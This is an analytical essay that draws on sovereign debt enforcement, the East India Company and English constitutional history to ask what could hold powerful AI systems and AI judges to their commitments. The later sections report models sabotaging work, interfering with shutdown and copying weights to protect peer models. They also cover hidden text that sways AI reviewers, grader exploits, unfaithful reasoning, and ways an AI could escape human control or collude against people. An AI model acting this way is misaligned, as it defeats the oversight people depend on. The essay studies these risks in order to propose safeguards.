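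Suppose access to credit is worth $2 billion a year to a country and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Losing that access for ever would cost the country $40 billion in present value. In the condition for keeping a promise, g ≤ p(S + V), the gain g is the debt, S is zero because nobody can seize anything, and V is $40 billion. The country gains by defaulting once it owes more than $40 billion, so lenders won't let its debt exceed that amount. Eaton and Gersovitz call this limit the credit ceiling. Each lender must know what the country owes to all the others, because two banks that each lend $30 billion without knowing about the other's loan would give the country a reason to default on both.

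The threat of default can therefore restrict lending even if no country ever defaults. Eaton and Gersovitz cite North Korea, which could no longer borrow after it defaulted and failed to reach a settlement that satisfied its lenders. But the prospect of losing credit does not always make borrowers repay. By the end of 1935, during the Great Depression, Latin American borrowers had stopped paying interest on 77 per cent of the dollar loans that Americans held.

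### The defaulter who saves

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argued that under fairly general conditions a reputation for repayment cannot support lending to sovereigns, because a country that can save abroad does not need loans to get through bad years.

Suppose its income alternates between 80 in bad years and 120 in good ones. An honest borrower takes a loan of 20 in each bad year and repays 21 in the next good year. A defaulter keeps the 21 it owes, deposits 20 of it abroad at the same 5 per cent interest, and withdraws 21 in the next bad year. In every later good year it deposits another 20. The two countries can spend:

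| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Honest borrower | 120 − 21 = 99 | 80 + 20 = 100 |
| Defaulter who saves | 120 − 20 = 100 | 80 + 21 = 101 |

The defaulter has 1 more to spend every year forever, even though nobody will lend to it again. Lenders can work this out too, so they would never have made the first loan.

Real incomes don't alternate so neatly, and two bad years in a row could use up the savings. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff answer that the defaulter can buy insurance with some of the money it would have used to repay its debt. Because it pays in advance, the insurer doesn't risk another default. If creditors have no legal rights, it is hard to see why anyone except the banks it defaulted on would refuse the business.

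The argument depends on the defaulter having somewhere safe to keep its money. In the example, it gains 2 every two years, so a chance of about one in ten that creditors seize each deposit of 21 would remove the gain. A default might also make other governments and firms less willing to trust the country in dealings unrelated to debt, and savings cannot replace those dealings. Bulow and Rogoff conclude that lending must rest on the direct sanctions available to creditors.

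### Reaching Argentina through its banks

Argentina defaulted on its foreign bonds in 2001. In 2005 and 2010 it offered holders new bonds worth much less, and most accepted. Some, including the hedge fund subsidiary NML Capital, refused and sued in New York, as the old bonds allowed. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2013) reports that Argentina had passed a law against paying them and that its courts refused to recognise foreign judgments in their favour.

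In the old bonds, Argentina promised to treat their holders at least as well as its other foreign creditors. A New York judge enforced this promise by ordering that whenever Argentina paid the holders of the new bonds, it also pay the plaintiffs the same percentage of what it owed them. Under the terms of the old bonds, the default had made the whole debt due at once, so paying one instalment of interest on the new bonds in full meant paying the plaintiffs everything they were owed, about $1.33 billion.

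Argentina's lawyer told the appeals court that the country would not voluntarily obey. But Argentina could not pay the holders of the new bonds without help. The Second Circuit's *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina* (2013) describes the route the money took:

1. Argentina sent it to the Bank of New York Mellon, the trustee for the new bonds.
2. The trustee forwarded it to the bonds' two registered owners, which held them on behalf of investors.
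3. The registered owners transferred it to a clearing system, which distributed it among financial institutions.
4. Those institutions paid the investors.

The order bound the trustee, the registered owners and the clearing systems, and exempted the intermediary banks. It only stopped firms within the court's reach from helping Argentina pay one group of bondholders without the other. It did not seize Argentine property, which American law largely protects, and Argentina could still pay with whatever money it liked.

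Argentina still did not pay. After the Supreme Court declined to hear its case in June 2014, it defaulted on the new bonds as well. A new government finally settled in 2016, and holdout creditors received more than $10 billion (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2018, *Sovereign defaults in court*). The court could make refusal expensive but could not forbid it, and the settlement came some fifteen years after the first default. Investors who had already accepted large losses bore part of the expense, because they now received nothing until the dispute ended.

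### What gives creditors their hold

Schumacher and colleagues collected 158 disputes in American and British courts and arbitration between 1976 and 2010, involving 34 governments in default. They left out suits by individual investors and counted several suits by one creditor against the same government as one. Creditors went to court in fewer than 10 per cent of debt crises in the 1980s and early 1990s, but in about half of those in the later years. The disputes ended as follows:

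| Outcome | Disputes |
|---|---|
| Settlement out of court | 85 |
| Still pending | 26 |
| Creditor failed | 14 |
| Government paid the judgment | 10 |
| Unknown | 23 |

Creditors rarely recovered money from governments by seizing their assets. They tried to seize presidential aircraft, an Argentine naval ship and dinosaur fossils on exhibition in Europe, but courts rejected most of these attempts. Disrupting a government's payments or trade worked better. In 2000 the hedge fund Elliott blocked an interest payment that Peru was about to make through the settlement company Euroclear, and Peru quickly paid Elliott about $58 million. In the Republic of Congo, creditors owed less than $500 million held up the country's oil exports for years.

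Governments' foreign borrowing fell almost to zero in years when creditors sued and tried to seize their assets. Between 2000 and 2010, no government facing such a suit in London or New York issued a bond in the same city. Firms from these countries went on borrowing abroad, which suggests that the lawsuits, and not only the countries' financial trouble, reduced government borrowing. *What Explains Sovereign Debt Litigation?* (2015) found that creditors were more likely to sue countries with open economies and little legal capacity, so the effect on a more self-sufficient country may be smaller.

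These findings give some support to Bulow and Rogoff's account, in which direct sanctions make sovereigns repay, and to Eaton and Gersovitz's, in which the threat of exclusion from credit does. Lawsuits make that threat more credible because a new lender has to worry that an old one will intercept its money. Exclusion then doesn't depend on every bank continuing to hold the default against the borrower.

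Some governments repay partly because their own citizens hold the debt. Broner, Martin and Ventura (2010) showed how this can protect foreigners too. If a default looks likely, foreign investors can sell their bonds to local banks and savers, whom the government does not want to harm. The government then has a reason to pay, and foreigners have a reason to lend because they can expect to find buyers. This protection depends on a working bond market and a government that cares about the local holders.

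### A company with an army

English and Dutch trading companies in Asia could punish others for breaking agreements long before their home governments could reliably punish the companies for doing the same. Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Charles II's charter of 1661 let it make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, but it was not yet strong enough to win a war against a large state. After losing a war against the Mughal Empire, it had to ask Emperor Aurangzeb for pardon in 1690 and pay him a fine of 150,000 rupees.

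The East India Company became stronger than the Mughal emperor as his empire broke up. In 1757 Robert Clive's small force defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, helped by local bankers who wanted the ruler gone and by a commander who changed sides. In 1765, after another victory, Emperor Shah Alam II granted the company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The taxes paid for soldiers, who won more territory to tax. Within ten years the company had stopped paying the emperor, who could no longer force it to pay because of an army his own grant had helped to finance. By the early nineteenth century the company had around 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army by common estimates.

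Parliament was better placed than the emperor to enforce rules, because the company sold its tea in London and its directors and shareholders lived in Britain. But members of Parliament had mixed interests. Historians estimate that perhaps a quarter of the House of Commons held company stock around 1770, and men who had made fortunes in India were buying seats. The company had also lent the government £3.2 million by 1708, and from 1767 it paid the Treasury £400,000 a year. A member who held stock and voted for strict rules might therefore lower both his own dividend and the government's income.

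Parliament gained leverage over the East India Company in 1772, when the company nearly ran out of money. Parliament lent it £1.4 million, and in return the Regulating Act of 1773 capped dividends until the company repaid the loan, required the directors to show ministers their correspondence from India, and set up a Supreme Court in Calcutta. In 1780 the court sent a sheriff and an armed party to enforce an order against a landowner, but the company's government in Bengal sent soldiers to stop them and arrested the sheriff's men. Parliament responded in 1781 by narrowing the court's jurisdiction.

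An act of 1784 went further by creating a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other royal advisers, which could read and change the directors' political instructions to India. The company kept its trade and the right to choose most of its officials. The act also declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation". But in the following decades the company's armies defeated Mysore, the Marathas and the Sikhs, often under governors whom ministers had approved. A letter took around six months to reach India, so officials in London frequently learned of a war too late to prevent it.

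Because the company's charters lasted twenty years, Parliament had regular chances to demand more. In 1813 it ended the company's monopoly on trade with India, except in tea, and asserted the Crown's sovereignty over the company's territory. In 1833 it ended the company's trading altogether. In 1858, 85 years after the Regulating Act, it transferred the company's government and army to the Crown. It did so in response to the rebellion of a large part of the Bengal army the year before, rather than to a breach of the charter.

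Parliament's growing control did little for the people with the least power over the company. The company kept collecting taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1770, which killed at least a million people and by some estimates several times as many. Warren Hastings, its former governor-general, was tried in Parliament from 1788 to 1795 for his conduct in India and acquitted.

The Dutch East India Company, chartered in 1602, could also make treaties, build forts and wage war. Many of its directors came from the merchant families who ran the Dutch cities and sat in the assemblies that were supposed to supervise it, so the company and its enforcer overlapped even more than in Britain. In the Banda Islands, the company enforced its own agreements. The islanders had signed agreements to sell it all their nutmeg but kept trading with others. In 1621 its governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, conquered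 the islands and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants.

No Dutch court or assembly ever brought the Dutch East India Company under control the way Parliament eventually did the English company. A war with Britain from 1780 to 1784 left it with debts it could not pay. A revolutionary government dismissed its directors in 1796 and took over its possessions and debts when its charter expired at the end of 1799.

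### Rulers who share their power

Parliament was trying to bind a company from outside, but a strong party can also bind itself by arranging matters so that it cannot break a promise alone. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast, argues that English kings became able to borrow in this way. Earlier kings had forced subjects to lend to them and repaid late or not at all. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million, mostly owed to London bankers.

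After the revolution of 1688 replaced James II, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and kings soon lost the power to dismiss judges at will. A king who wanted to default now needed the agreement of people who might lose by it. He also knew that Parliament could remove him, as it had removed James. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to about 3 per cent in the late 1730s. North and Weingast took this as evidence that lenders trusted the new arrangement.

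Critics doubt that the constitution deserves so much credit. Gregory Clark (1996) examined returns on land and other private assets from 1540 to 1800 and found no sign that 1688 had made property more secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after the revolution, and rose and fell with wars. David Stasavage (2003) argued that lenders' confidence depended on which party held power. Lenders felt reassured under the Whigs, whose supporters included many of the government's creditors, and worried under a Tory majority.

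In Stasavage's account, who shares power matters more than the fact that it is shared. A king who must consult an assembly is a safe borrower if lenders or their allies sit in it. East India Company stockholders in the Commons had the same kind of influence, but they could use it to protect the company, which Parliament was meant to restrain. In both cases, the reliability of the promise depends on whether the people who must consent to breaking it have an interest in keeping it.

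### What could hold a powerful AI system

These studies cover debts, companies and kings rather than AI, so applying them to AI systems is inference, except where Salib and Goldstein make the connection themselves. They point out that AI systems need computing power for any goal and humans currently own all the computers. A court could act through those owners, as one acted through the Bank of New York Mellon in Argentina's case. A court that could not punish an AI system might still order data centres to stop running it, chip makers to stop supplying it and banks to stop moving its money.

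Such dependence lasts only until the system can replace what people supply. Suppose, for illustration, that a system gets 100 units of value a year from its computing power, and that without human supplies a fifth of its remaining chips fail each year. If it needs five years to build its own chip factories, it gets about 269 units over those years instead of 500, so it loses 231 by breaking with people. If it needs only one year, it loses 20. A promise that was safe when factories took five years to build could therefore become unsafe once they take less time, even if the system's goals stay the same.

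Suppliers also have to refuse to serve a party that breaks its bargain. The court order that NML won against Argentina worked on firms that had more to lose by defying a New York court than by displeasing Argentina. An AI system could offer a data centre far more than Argentina paid its trustee, or move to a country whose courts would not enforce such an order. The bankers who backed the East India Company in 1757 also expected to profit from its victory, but they lost most of their influence once it ruled Bengal.

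Assets that a court can freeze, such as a system's money in a bank or its reserved time in a data centre, help for a similar reason, because they work like a bond. But a system that could store money or computing power beyond the reach of any court would be in the position of Bulow and Rogoff's saver, and being shut out of later trade would do it little harm. Anyone relying on future trade to keep an AI system honest would therefore want to know what it had put aside, just as each of a country's lenders needs to know the country's total debt.

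If several AI systems of similar ability depended on the same courts and markets, each might help to punish one that attacked those institutions, even where human courts were too weak to do so alone. Indian states had equally good reasons to unite against the East India Company, but Hyderabad and the Marathas helped it defeat Mysore in 1792. Within about 25 years, the Company had made Hyderabad a dependent ally and broken the Marathas' power. A rival protects people only if it expects to do better under the existing rules than from a share of the spoils. AI systems that could inspect each other might also find it easier than Indian rulers did to form an alliance, one that excluded people.

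Power could also be shared by technical means. An AI system might be able to act on certain matters only with keys held by several people, companies or governments, much as English kings needed Parliament's consent to tax. But those kings accepted their limits after losing wars and thrones, and an AI system strong enough to do without the keys would have no such reason to accept its own. People would therefore have to impose the arrangement while the system still needed them. The keyholders would also need to stand to lose something if the system broke its promise, because otherwise it could buy their consent.

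In other ways these cases are too encouraging. Argentina could not copy itself or move its territory. Its creditors could wait fifteen years, and Parliament could spend decades correcting its mistakes, whereas an AI system might complete an attack in days. The East India Company acted through people who wanted to retire to England, where a court could reach them, and its soldiers sometimes refused orders. Copies of an AI system might have no separate interests for anyone to appeal to.

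The enforcers were seldom weaker overall than the parties they bound. The United States backed the New York court, and Parliament controlled a navy that the company needed. They were weak only at a distance or against property they could not reach. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI system able to win with little effort or loss, and with nothing to gain from trade, would have no reason to cooperate with people. People facing such a system would be closer to the position of Shah Alam II than to that of Parliament, because he had nothing left that the company needed when it stopped paying him.

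## Courts, arbitrators and escrow agents run by AI

If an AI agent is too capable for human judges to hold to its bargains, an AI judge might be able to. But AI judges will probably be needed sooner than that because of the volume of disputes. Suppose agents make a billion small contracts a year and one in a thousand leads to a dispute. If each of those million disputes takes a person an hour, hearing them all would take about 600 people working full time. An agent that needs a ruling within a minute to continue its work could not wait for a person to decide.

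Online marketplaces already use software to settle disputes. Colin Rule, who used to run dispute resolution at eBay, has said that the company handled about 60 million disputes a year and that software settled around 90 per cent of them without staff. That software mostly guided buyers and sellers through standard offers, whereas an AI judge would have to decide who was right.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

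The best-known attempt is the AI arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association, which is also behind the Legal Context Protocol. It became available on 3 November 2025, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It handles two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. The association built it with a McKinsey subsidiary and trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, as Mondaq's *International Arbitration* reports.

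The order of the steps below comes from National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), and the fee and deadlines from Mondaq:

1. Both sides agree to use the system. The claimant pays $2,500, which also covers the human arbitrator, and the other side has ten business days to answer.
2. The parties take turns to upload their arguments, exhibits and legal authorities, with ten days for each round.
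3. The system checks for conflicts of interest. The association then assigns a human arbitrator, to whom either side may object.
4. The system summarises the case, and the parties point out mistakes in the summary.
5. The human arbitrator reads the summary and the parties' comments, and confirms how the system should structure its analysis.
6. The system drafts the legal analysis and an award, which can include damages and costs.
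7. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and issues it as his own award.

The association claims that this saves at least 20 to 25 per cent of the time and 35 to 45 per cent of the cost of an ordinary documents-only arbitration. But Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced an award by March 2026, so these figures come from tests, not real cases. One reason for the lack of awards is that both sides must agree to use the system. A lawyer with more than twenty years of practice, writing for Mondaq, could not recall a dispute in which both parties wanted to arbitrate at all.

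According to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), the association plans to extend the system to other kinds of dispute later in 2026, but considers it unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complicated facts. The price would also have to fall a long way before the system could help a café owner with a complaint about a $200 menu translation. The fee pays for a person's time, so the obvious way to lower it is to have that person spend less time on each case. The association has not published firm guidance on how closely the human must read the file. If 5 per cent of drafts were wrong and the reviewer caught a third of those, about 3.3 per cent of awards would still be wrong. Reviewers might also become less alert after reading many correct drafts.

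### An award that a Quebec court set aside

The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned an arbitrator who had delegated too much to AI. Osman, a company that provides supported housing, claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body for places it had kept available. The contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the notice came almost three years after the health body refused to pay. The arbitrator heard both sides for half a day and dismissed the claim as too late.

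Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that the arbitrator's analysis cited three court cases, an arbitral award and an academic article that do not exist, along with one real decision that did not support his point. Osman asked the court to annul the award. Quebec courts cannot annul an award for being wrong, and the judge agreed with the arbitrator that the 90-day clause was valid. The judge still annulled the award because the parties had chosen a particular person to decide their case and were entitled to his reasons, but the arbitrator had handed part of his decision to an AI tool. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of its kind.

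The court did not ban AI. An arbitrator may use it as he might a researcher or a translator. A court may also let an award stand if the breach could not have changed the result. In an earlier American case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the challenger accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a case in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*.

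Fake citations, which a lawyer can find in minutes, revealed that the Quebec arbitrator had used AI. If he had let a model write the whole award and then checked every reference, he would have delegated just as much and left little trace. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect that kind of delegation.

### Where AI may decide alone

Guidelines from several arbitration bodies bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to AI. An international treaty, the New York Convention, also lets courts refuse to enforce a foreign award if the procedure was not what the parties agreed, as Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* explains. That objection is much weaker if the parties knowingly agree to an AI arbitrator. Some laws would still rule one out. In France, for example, only a natural person can serve as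 an arbitrator in a domestic case.

No national court system appears to let AI decide contested cases alone. In 2022, Estonia denied the many news reports that it was building a "robot judge". The same year, China's Supreme People's Court ruled out letting AI decide cases in place of judges. The European Union's AI Act states that humans must make the final decisions. In June 2026, an English High Court judge, Joanna Smith, suggested that AI could decide simple traffic or parking disputes (Janes, 2026, *Judge Says AI Could Be Used To Decide Simple Cases*).

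These rules matter less for escrow. A winner who needs a court to collect the money also needs a judgment or award that the court will recognise. But if an AI system already controls the café owner's $10,000, it can pay the furniture company as soon as it decides that the chairs arrived. The owner would then have to sue to get the money back, and any argument over whether a machine may judge would come after the payment.

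### Experiments on AI judging

In *Judge AI* (2025), the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied in whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, though sympathy should have made no legal difference. The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by about 45 percentage points between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants, while precedent had no detectable effect. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, and Posner and Saran could not find a prompt that made it behave more like the judges.

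Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 on a car accident case in which 61 federal judges had been free to reach their own conclusions about the governing law. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge, because a judge who departs from a rule may be avoiding an unjust result. Each experiment also used a single case with a clear legal answer, which is not much like a dispute over whether a translation was good enough.

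On harder questions, models have been much less consistent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave three leading models 500 legal questions drawn from real cases, repeating each question verbatim with the randomness setting at zero. Depending on the model, the answer about which party should win changed at least once for roughly a tenth to a half of the questions. Choi (2025) found that models' readings of legal language depended heavily on how he phrased the question, which model he used and how he processed its output. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well be more consistent, but a party with the right to phrase the question would still have a reason to try different wordings.

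Text planted in the evidence can also sway a model. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 academic papers telling AI reviewers to give positive reviews, some of them in white type that people would not notice. A furniture company could do the same in a delivery note without much skill. Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed that some models used as graders would mark an answer correct even if it was little more than a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:".

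Models also seem to favour text like their own. Laurito and colleagues found that models preferred machine-written product descriptions, and a similar bias in an AI judge could hurt people who write their own complaints. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare summaries and found that the better a model became at recognising its own writing, the more it favoured that writing. If a judge has this bias and the company's agent runs on the same model, the café owner starts at a disadvantage before the judge considers any evidence about the chairs.

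### The case for AI judges

None of this settles whether AI should judge disputes, because some human judges are also inconsistent or corrupt. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) found that in one Miami court, Colombian asylum applicants had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and 88 per cent before another. In Chicago in the 1980s, an undercover investigation led to the conviction of 15 judges, many of them for taking bribes. And without an AI judge, a dispute over $10 would usually not be heard at all.

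The law professor Eugene Volokh has argued that people should evaluate an AI judge by the opinions it writes. He would in principle accept software as a judge if it could regularly beat human judges in a blind contest of written opinions.

A court can also run a test on an AI judge that nobody can run on a person. It can resubmit the same case with the parties' names swapped, or with the café owner's complaint rewritten in polished prose, and see whether the verdict changes. It can run each case twenty times and send it to a human if the verdicts are closely split. Repetition costs little and reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

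AI judges are harder to bribe in one respect, because a model has no personal use for money. But someone writes its instructions and can replace it with another version, and that person can be bribed. A corrupt human judge controls only the cases in her own courtroom, whereas an engineer who alters the model can affect cases for every customer that uses it. The gain from bribing that engineer therefore grows with the number of customers, as does the gain from deceiving a shared auditor.

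### Four ways an AI judge can fail

A single AI model can repeat the same mistake across many cases, whereas human judges with the same error rate make different mistakes. A model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time may wrongly rule against every customer whose contract contains a certain clause, and a seller who notices will put that clause in every contract. Automation has already multiplied a single mistake in this way. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a crude formula to calculate welfare recipients' supposed debts, and unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

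A skilled litigant may be able to manipulate an AI judge even if the judge is impartial and competent. The law firm Dechert already advises clients to organise their submissions "with AI readability in mind". The American Arbitration Association offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning as its AI arbitrator to predict an outcome from one side's documents. The simulator could help an honest party decide to settle, but it could also let a company test different versions of its story, much as a travel agency could test photos on its own copy of a hotel-rating model. A company with ten thousand disputes a year can spread the cost of this testing over all of them, an advantage that a café owner with one dispute lacks.

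**Shared flaws.** Suppose the furniture company's agent misreads "delivery by 1 May" and sends the chairs late in good faith. A judge that runs on the same model may misread the clause the same way and find no breach, without any collusion between the two. In the condition for keeping a promise, g ≤ p(S + V), this lowers p, the chance that a breach is caught, for exactly the breaches this agent is likely to commit. If the judge misses half of the breaches that another judge would catch, and there is no later business to lose (V = 0), the bond S has to double.

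Using a different company's model only partly avoids shared errors. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even across developers. Kolt expects most AI agents that write, interpret or enforce law to run on a handful of base models, so a flaw in one could affect legislation and judgments at the same time.

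An AI judge might also knowingly give a wrong ruling to help another AI system. Potter and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, for a similar behaviour they call peer-preservation. In simulated tasks where doing the job properly would lead to another model's shutdown, the models sometimes inserted errors into their work, interfered with the shutdown or tried to save the other model by copying its weights. They did this even for models they had found uncooperative, though more for cooperative ones.

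The scenarios were artificial, and most contract disputes end with a company paying money, which does not threaten any model. The result is more relevant to the penalties that scholars have suggested for lawbreaking agents, which Kolt describes as including disabling or destroying the agent. An AI judge asked to impose such a penalty would be in much the same position as the models in the experiment.

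AI systems could collude even if they felt no sympathy for each other. If two systems take turns as judge and as party, both gain when each is lenient toward the other. Systems that could verify each other's behaviour could sustain this arrangement without exchanging messages, and the human customers would lose out.

### When institutions no longer need people

A larger worry, even if every AI judge is honest, is that AI agents may come to make and enforce law as well as being subject to it. Kolt raises this in *Superintelligence and Law* and argues that using law to restrain AI agents becomes circular if the agents increasingly produce the law. For example, an agent that helps to write financial rules could make them lenient for transactions by agents. There are small precedents for AI helping with the drafting. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and Anthropic credits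 several Claude models as contributors to the document that guides Claude's behaviour.

He also describes ways in which law could slip out of human reach without anyone intending it. AI systems might change rules faster than people can learn them, write judgments that people cannot follow, or set standards of care that no person could meet. Kolt calls the result legal disempowerment. He draws on *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), whose argument covers the economy, culture and the state as well as the courts. It runs roughly as follows:

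1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers.
2. As AI systems become cheaper and better at these tasks, each institution replaces some of its people, and those that refuse fall behind their competitors.
3. People lose the influence they had through their work and cooperation, including the power to refuse.
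4. The effects reinforce one another. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on changing laws, and a state that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes has less reason to stop it.

Courts are a good example of the third step. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings. A thief could be hanged only if twelve jurors agreed to convict, and jurors used that power to soften the law. A model that applies the rule correctly in every case, as GPT-5 did in Posner and Saran's experiment, would have sentenced these thieves to death. One could instruct an AI judge to be merciful, but then mercy would depend on whoever wrote the instruction.

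The argument is easy to overstate. Institutions also look after children and pensioners, who contribute little labour, and voters can keep legal control of a court that employs none of them. Cheap AI lawyers could give ordinary people more influence over the law than they have now. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voters can enforce their control only while officials, police and soldiers still obey them, and AI might take those jobs too. The argument is about incentives over decades, and nobody has measured how fast the process would go or whether it has begun in the courts. Its second step is at least recognisable in the costs of AI arbitration, where the money goes to paying the human.

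### Safeguards for AI enforcers

A right of appeal to a human judge is the most familiar safeguard. If an appeal costs $2,500, it is worthwhile for someone who has lost $10,000 only if she has more than a 25 per cent chance of winning, and it is never worthwhile for someone who has lost $200. A court could pay for a thousand human hearings by charging $2.50 on each of a million disputes. Someone would then have to choose which thousand cases to hear, and if an AI system chose them, it could leave out the cases it had decided wrongly.

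Using judges from rival developers makes it less likely that a judge and a party share a model. If three judges are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong in only 2.8 per cent of cases. If half of each judge's errors are shared by all three, that rises to about 5.8 per cent. Rivalry between developers reduces favouritism only to the extent that models side with their own developers' interests, and Potter and colleagues found that models also protected other companies' models.

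Random re-trial by human panels, like the repeat readings in Gujarat, catches repeated bad verdicts more easily than a single one. An AI judge could choose to favour one side only in a single million-dollar case, so the court should rehear all the largest cases, sample the small ones, and draw the sample only after the verdicts are in. The panels must also be able to recognise a bad verdict, which becomes harder as the disputes grow more technical.

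Written reasons give the panels something to check, as the fake citations in Quebec did, but they are poor evidence of how a model decided. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time. For an appeal, it may be enough that the reasons are sound, whatever produced them. In a close case, though, a capable model could probably write convincing reasons for either side, so a bias could go unnoticed even if every opinion read well.

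Controlling the final transfer requires less human judgement than any other safeguard. The AI judge decides the case, but a bank or a short program pays out only within limits that people set. Awards under $500 might be paid immediately, while larger ones wait two days for a person's approval. The program would also need a daily limit on the total paid to each recipient, because otherwise a dishonest judge could split a million dollars into ten thousand payments of $100. These limits cap the loss from a wrong verdict even when people cannot tell whether the verdict is right.

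In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a fuller division of powers. AI agents write the working rules as smart contracts, software carries them out, and humans decide who is responsible for what happens. Only humans can change the basic rules. If they fail to respond to a warning, software freezes the suspect activity. Freezing by default makes sense for money in escrow, because a delay usually does less harm than a wrong payment, but a company could try to trigger a freeze to delay a customer's refund. The design relies on most agents' owners being reasonable and keeping their agents under control.

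All these safeguards take time and money, and a court or escrow service that dropped them would be faster and cheaper than its competitors. Customers would rarely notice the difference in any one dispute. The law would therefore probably have to require every provider to keep large transfers under human control, and this rule would have to be adopted while people still run the institutions that could impose it.
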